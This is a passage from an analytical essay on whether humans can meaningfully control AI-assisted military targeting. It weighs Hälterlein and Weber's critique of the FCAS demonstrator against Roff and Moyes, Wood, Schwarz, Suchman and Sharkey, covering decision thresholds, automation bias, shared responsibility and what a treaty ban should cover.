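On a busy street, the software could not usefully show the operator every vehicle, so someone would have to set a decision threshold, the probability above which the screen shows an object as a likely target. In an invented example, a hundred vehicles are in view, ten of them are real targets, and each check takes 30 seconds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
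| Vehicles flagged | 27 | 9 |
| Real targets among them | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | 18 | 3 |
| Real targets missed | 1 | 4 |
| Time to check every flagged vehicle | 13.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

With the low threshold, an operator who approved everything unchecked would attack 18 vehicles that were not targets. The high threshold reduces this to three, but four air-defence vehicles would stay off the list and could shoot at approaching aircraft. Carefully reviewing the list removes only false alarms. To find the missed targets as well, the operator would have to inspect all hundred vehicles, which takes 50 minutes. Even with the low threshold, checking every listed vehicle takes 36.5 minutes less than that, so a full review of the list preserves some of the gain in speed.

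Hälterlein and Weber call the choice of threshold arbitrary, but a designer can give reasons for it. Let *F* be how bad a false alarm is and *M* how bad a missed target is, and suppose the software gives a probability *p* that an object is a target. Flagging the object has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 90 per cent; if a miss is four times as bad, it should be 20 per cent. But the calculation needs a value for *F*, which covers both the operator's wasted seconds and the people who die if the operator approves a false alarm. Engineers cannot get that value from the data. Hälterlein and Weber are therefore still right on their main point, that somebody has made a moral judgement before the operator sees the screen and the operator may not know what it was.

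The formula also assumes that the percentages are accurate, so that about 83 of every hundred objects rated at 83 per cent are SA-22s. The percentages from a system tested on synthetic video may not be accurate when the scene includes tarpaulins and lookalike trucks. Hälterlein uses the term pseudo-objectivity because an exact percentage can be as wrong as a label given without one.

The working group struggled with the percentages too. Participants asked whether 83 per cent meant "engage" or "do not engage", and one warned that 80 per cent seems high to some observers and low to others. Koch cites military reporting terms in which "likely" covers anything from 30 to 90 per cent, which includes all four ratings on the slides. He also notes that a fixed threshold could imply accepting, for example, two attacks on civilians in every hundred. The screen shows a probability, but a speaker in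 Berlin said that rules of engagement will never specify a percentage, that the person using the system has to "be sure", and that whoever acts is legally responsible.

### Whether operators really check

Hälterlein and Weber's remaining objection is automation bias. They write that users rarely question such systems and even tend to think them infallible, and they cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), *Does automation bias decision-making?* Participants carried out a simulated flight task, some with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Participants without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully valid indicators (errors of commission).

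Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research on automation bias and concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. Training people, or instructing them to verify the machine's recommendations, does not prevent it. This is a problem for Koch, who relies on training and on an interface that prompts the operator to check. Because the bias also affects teams, adding a second operator is not guaranteed to correct it.

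The threshold affects which errors the bias is likely to cause. A low threshold makes errors of commission more likely because the operator sees more false alarms, while a high one makes errors of omission more likely because it hides more real targets.

This research shows that human review is weaker than it looks, but not that users hardly ever question a machine. The 1999 experiment involved neither weapons nor modern image recognition. Hälterlein suspects that a figure such as 83 per cent makes the bias worse by suggesting objectivity. It might, but a rating of 62 per cent could also warn an operator that the label may be wrong. Koch's design would allow a test, since users identify vehicles with and without AI support. A useful version would include wrong labels and count how many the operators caught.

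The FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* (2022), the working group's own minutes, records that operators want as much relief as possible and want to trust that the software works and is certified. This suggests that the pressure to trust is real. Their attitude is understandable in a cockpit, but it is close to the one Koch wants to prevent.

Like Sharkey, Hälterlein and Weber use the example of the Patriot missiles that hit two friendly aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. Following Cummings, they say that automation bias contributed to the deaths. They date the incidents to 2004 instead of March and April 2003, during the invasion, but this error does not affect the argument. The working group drew a different lesson from the same weapon. The minutes of 2022 and the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) both mention Patriot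 as a system that has used automation for thirty years without raising significant questions, since humans perform the critical functions. But the three deaths do raise a significant question, because they show that a human in a critical position may fail to stop a machine's error, though not that every human will.

### Two conclusions of different strength

Hälterlein and Weber conclude that meaningful human control is impossible for a military that insists on the speed gains of automation. They also conclude, though this claim needs different evidence, that real control does not seem feasible even for a military willing to give up those gains.

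Hälterlein's claim about speed is largely right if it is treated as a matter of degree. More checking slows the system down, and an air force that wants to save every possible second will leave too little time for judgement. The Airbus engineers acknowledged this trade-off in their white paper. But a slower system could still save some time, and the demonstrator does not rule that out.

Much of the case for the broader claim depends on the need for speed. Without time pressure, the operator could run every check, and the designers could drop the threshold and present all hundred vehicles, if someone had 50 minutes to look at them. Automation bias would remain, though probably in a weaker form, and the software's classification would be just as hard to understand. The broader claim therefore depends mainly on whether people can verify a target without relying on the software's output. They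 sometimes can, with a clear image or a second source of intelligence, but may fail if the target is under a tarpaulin in a row of similar trucks.

A screenshot of one system cannot show that meaningful human control is impossible. The makers called the demonstrator a mock-up and a first demonstration, perhaps still far from a real technical solution, and by October 2022 they were showing new screens with other vehicles. Hälterlein and Weber have found faults in one early design, but they would need a more general argument to show that no design could work, and the theory of assemblages does not provide one. The screenshot also does not show what happens away from the operator's desk, where several of the advocates would place part of the control.

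Hälterlein has put the broader claim more cautiously elsewhere. In the German article for FIfF-Kommunikation, he and Weber say that even without the time pressure, it seems inappropriate to hold operators legally responsible for the system's potentially lethal errors. In his chapter, he calls it "highly questionable" whether individual responsibility is possible, but allows that it might be in manageable and unambiguous combat situations. He adds that the software would hardly be needed in such situations, and that an operator might still not understand its output.

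The evidence best supports the chapter's version. It identifies a real problem for the designers of FCAS, because a decision support system is most useful when there are too many objects for a person to sort, which is also when a person is least able to check it. The fairness point is also sound. If the software, the threshold and the time limit leave an operator unable to detect an error, the people who chose them should share the blame.

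Hälterlein ends by asking whether *Innere Führung*, if it means knowing the limits of obedience, might require Koch's conscientious soldier to press neither "Confirm" nor "Reject" and refuse the task altogether. He doubts that such refusals would stop the development of these weapons worldwide, and he wants explicit prohibitions instead of more appeals to individual responsibility.

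## Where Hälterlein and the advocates disagree

### Too vague, or impossible?

Most critics of meaningful human control complain that its meaning is unclear. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in the treaty talks. Some take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others would accept control spread among everyone who developed and deployed the weapon. He also finds the word too passive, since a user can have a kill switch without any duty to think about using it. He proposes "mindful" human control, under which users stay attentive and watch for their own tiredness and bias. The interface could help by making them confirm from other sources that no civilians are nearby before they approve an attack.

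Roff and Moyes had answered the charge of vagueness ten years earlier. They left the details open to help governments agree, and they thought diplomats who fixated on the word "meaningful" had mistaken a placeholder for a definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini conceded in the title of their paper, *Filling the Empty Box*, that the concept lacked content, and they set out to supply it.

Negotiators have since replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" but kept much of its meaning. Wood (2026) reports in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the UN expert group now writes of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The group probably changed the wording because some governments found the older phrase too political. In its 2025 draft, it asks that the effects of these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which is close to Roff and Moyes's list.

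A more precise definition of meaningful human control would not satisfy Hälterlein. According to the abstract of his article with Weber, feminist studies of technology have "refuted" the understanding of autonomy behind the concept. If so, nobody can have the control being defined, however precise the definition. Attentiveness would help Holland Michel's operator little, because a person can concentrate fully on the red squares and still not know why the software drew them.

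But the vagueness is a problem for Hälterlein and Weber too. To show that control is impossible, they would have to say how much of it would be enough, and they never do. Like the advocates, they want control to mean more than pressing a green or red button at the last second. They then fault the demonstrator because soldiers could not fully understand its output. Roff and Moyes ask for sufficient transparency and sufficient confidence in the information, not full understanding, and admit that it is hard to specify what is sufficient. Operators can have much more control than a button gives them even if they are far from fully understanding the system.

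### Control away from the screen

Several advocates want people to exercise much of the control before an operator looks at a screen. Roff and Moyes would do this partly through limits on area and duration. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats control as a chain of judgements by designers, commanders and operators, in which operators may have the least control.

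Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, takes this furthest and defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Wood is concerned with the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, rather than the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. His example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and that nobody needs to monitor on a screen during the attack. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so its users keep it away from farmland or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on their vehicles. They can also limit its range, make it switch itself off after an hour, require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, and load a list of markings it must not strike.

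Hälterlein's objections to the demonstrator apply only partly to control of this kind.

| Objection | Limits set before launch | Choices made in design |
|---|---|---|
| Checking costs speed | Hardly applies, since planners do their thinking beforehand | Hardly applies, since engineers do not work at the pace of battle |
| Nobody can trace how the software reached its result | Applies unless tests show how often it errs in similar conditions | Applies to neural networks, though engineers can still measure errors |
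| The threshold hides a moral judgement | Applies unless the planners set it or know it | Applies directly, since designers may choose it |
| People trust the machine too much | Applies if planners rely on software to learn what is in the area | Applies if designers trust good test results too readily |

The objection about tracing is the hardest to settle. Planners could use software that nobody can trace if they knew how it performs where they plan to send it. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, published in the same journal issue as Hälterlein and Weber's article, argues similarly that unreliability should affect how, when and where armies use a weapon but does not justify blanket conclusions.

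Suchman (2025), in *Il/legal War*, gives a good reason to doubt that testing is enough. Tests can show that software meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the battle. Engineers normally check that fit through repeated trials in realistic conditions, which Suchman thinks are impossible for complex and deadly weapons. Opponents will also try to defeat the engineers' assumptions, and covering a radar with a tarpaulin may be enough. Just Security concedes that no testing regime can predict every outcome, especially against an adaptable enemy.

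Both sides agree that engineers make morally weighty choices when they select training data and lay out an interface, but they describe those choices differently. Just Security regards them as opportunities to build human judgement into the weapon, whereas Hälterlein and Weber worry that calling the machine autonomous hides them. Either description can be right. If a commander approves a threshold for a particular mission and tells the operator what it is, people are exercising control through it. If a contractor chose the same number years ago and nobody has looked at it since, a human made the choice but no one is using it to control the attack. Just Security therefore wants states to specify who exercises judgement, and where and when they do so.

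Limits of place, time and target largely serve to keep weapons inside the manageable situations that Hälterlein's chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* makes an exception for. He doubts that software would add much in those situations. That is fair for a program that helps a person sort through a crowd of vehicles, but less fair for Wood's anti-tank weapon, which could destroy tanks at a distance even when nothing else is in the field.

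These limits work badly for the drone over the town, because its commander cannot pick a time when no civilians will be about. They also help little when the targets are people. Suchman points out that no one has a definition of a civilian that an engineer could turn into a recognition program, because the law essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Her argument does not extend to defences that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming device with no one aboard.

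### Responsibility when agency is shared

Hälterlein and Weber think it is inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for the system's lethal errors. They do not say who should be responsible instead, or how anyone could assign responsibility without giving up the view that people are inseparable from the networks in which they act.

Wood answers that machines do not act at all. They execute processes, and the people who knowingly set those processes going are responsible for the results. He imagines an office thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels. One day a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to visit, but the owner forgets this and wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature. The owner was still in control of the thermostat. Wood calls such a machine "will-extending", because a competent user decides what should happen and can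 roughly foresee what the machine will do.

With a "will-offloading" system, the user effectively lets the machine decide. Wood's main example is decision support software. Users see its recommendation before forming their own view, and many come to trust it more than themselves. At that point, in Wood's words, they are "meat-robots pressing buttons", even if they formally approve every strike.

A defender of fully autonomous weapons thus shares Hälterlein's worry about systems like the demonstrator, and even thinks they can create greater moral and legal hazards than weapons that attack alone. This exposes a gap in Hälterlein's case, because the demonstrator leaves the decision to attack with an operator and so is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The faults he and Weber found in it may be specific to decision support. Evidence that hurried people tend to agree with a machine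 has little bearing on a weapon whose users made all their decisions the day before the attack.

Wood's distinction is hard to apply when a commander chooses the time and place of an attack from a map compiled by software, because the commander may have offloaded the decision before launching anything. Wood also sets a low bar for control. On his account, someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the weapon but is using it criminally. This standard lets a court hold someone responsible, but Roff and Moyes also wanted control to protect the people whom the bullets might hit, so they require the user to know the setting in which the weapon is used.

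Like Wood, Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, but her position is much closer to Hälterlein's. Fischer and Ravizza tie responsibility to a kind of control in which people act through a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Wood thinks a machine can be such a mechanism. Schwarz (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, stresses that the decision must be the person's own, and that the person must be free of undue influence and know enough to foresee the outcome. She doubts that a soldier working at machine speed with opaque software can meet these conditions. One of her examples is a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. An operator who saw only the label "wolf" might never suspect this.

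Schwarz questioned whether people could meaningfully control autonomous weapons in a post that the ICRC published in 2018, six years before Hälterlein and Weber's article. Like them, she describes people and machines as a joint arrangement and worries about speed and automation bias. But she considers meaningful human control a useful legal concept because it can secure a minimum of human involvement while advanced militaries push for more autonomy. Hälterlein and Weber do not consider this possibility. An imperfect human check may still stop some bad attacks, and a law that requires one prevents armies from removing it. Hälterlein would rightly stress the risk that an army cites the check as proof of control even when the person doing it has only three seconds.

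Suchman's position is the most awkward for Hälterlein, because he and Weber take much of their theory from her. She too holds that autonomy belongs to people and machines together, not to either alone. But she infers that different arrangements of people and machines make different actions possible, and that we should ask how far each arrangement allows people to be responsible. An operator with an hour and an independent source of intelligence is better placed to be responsible than one with a few seconds and a percentage. Suchman uses Sharkey's scale to make this comparison, and she calls the demand for meaningful human control vital to limiting the further automation of war. The theory of assemblages therefore does not by itself refute meaningful human control, since Suchman, one of the theory's originators, uses it to explain what control requires.

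Suchman herself objects that the debate takes the war for granted. Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in which an American official asked for help spying on UN delegates in order to win support for the war. The government charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to challenge the war's legality in court. The invasion had gone ahead despite enormous public opposition.

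Suchman thinks meaningful human control should include democratic control over decisions to go to war, and perhaps a refusal to deploy a weapon at all in an illegal war. This would not help an operator decide whether to attack a particular truck, but it would address whether the war itself is legitimate. Better screens and longer deadlines do not address this, since an air force could check every target carefully in a war that its government had no right to start.

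### What the law should prohibit

Hälterlein's political conclusions are close to those of the campaigners. He raises the case of the soldier who refuses to press either button, and asks whether engineers who take ethics seriously should refuse to develop military technology at all. He also asks whether Koch's accountable responsibility should mean opposing autonomous weapons. He regards ethics by design and voluntary commitments as ultimately ineffective.

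Roff and Moyes reached a similar view from the history of science. They recall that work on nuclear weapons continued after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on states in 1955 to renounce the weapons, whereas biologists halted research on recombinant DNA for a time in the 1970s. They conclude that it may be unreasonable to expect engineers to build in human control unless outsiders demand it.

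Sharkey also agrees with Hälterlein that no one can meaningfully control autonomous weapons themselves. They disagree about software that offers a human a list of targets. Sharkey accepts it if the human has time to deliberate, whereas Hälterlein and Weber doubt that people would have real control even then.

That difference greatly affects what a treaty would ban. Schwarz describes ATLAS, a US Army programme intended to let ground vehicles identify and engage targets three times as fast as crews could by hand. It presents the crew with a list of objects of interest. If nobody can control AI-assisted targeting, a ban on uncontrollable weapons would cover ATLAS and the targeting software planned for FCAS, and could also cover the warship's automatic anti-missile gun.

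Wood calls some versions of the advocates' standard a ban in disguise, because requiring direct human control over each attack would rule out defensive systems that have been in use for years. Hälterlein and Weber's broader claim would rule out far more. Amoroso and Tamburrini, by contrast, make explicit exceptions for defences against incoming fire. Governments that would not agree to negotiate a binding treaty in November 2026 are unlikely to accept one that also bans their targeting software.

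Hälterlein could reply that the law need not mention control. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by type, and they could do the same for machines that hunt people. His call for "explicit prohibitions" fits this approach, although he does not specify which weapons they should cover. But the drafters would still need a reason to ban these machines and keep the anti-missile gun. Part of the reason would be that a crew on the open sea can largely foresee what the gun will hit, which is a judgement about how much control the crew has.

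If a ban on autonomous weapons covered only those that attack without further human action, it would also leave legal the demonstrator software on which Hälterlein bases his case, because an operator has to press "Confirm". To prohibit its use by an operator who simply approves what the screen shows, states would have to accept Roff and Moyes's premise that such approval is not control.
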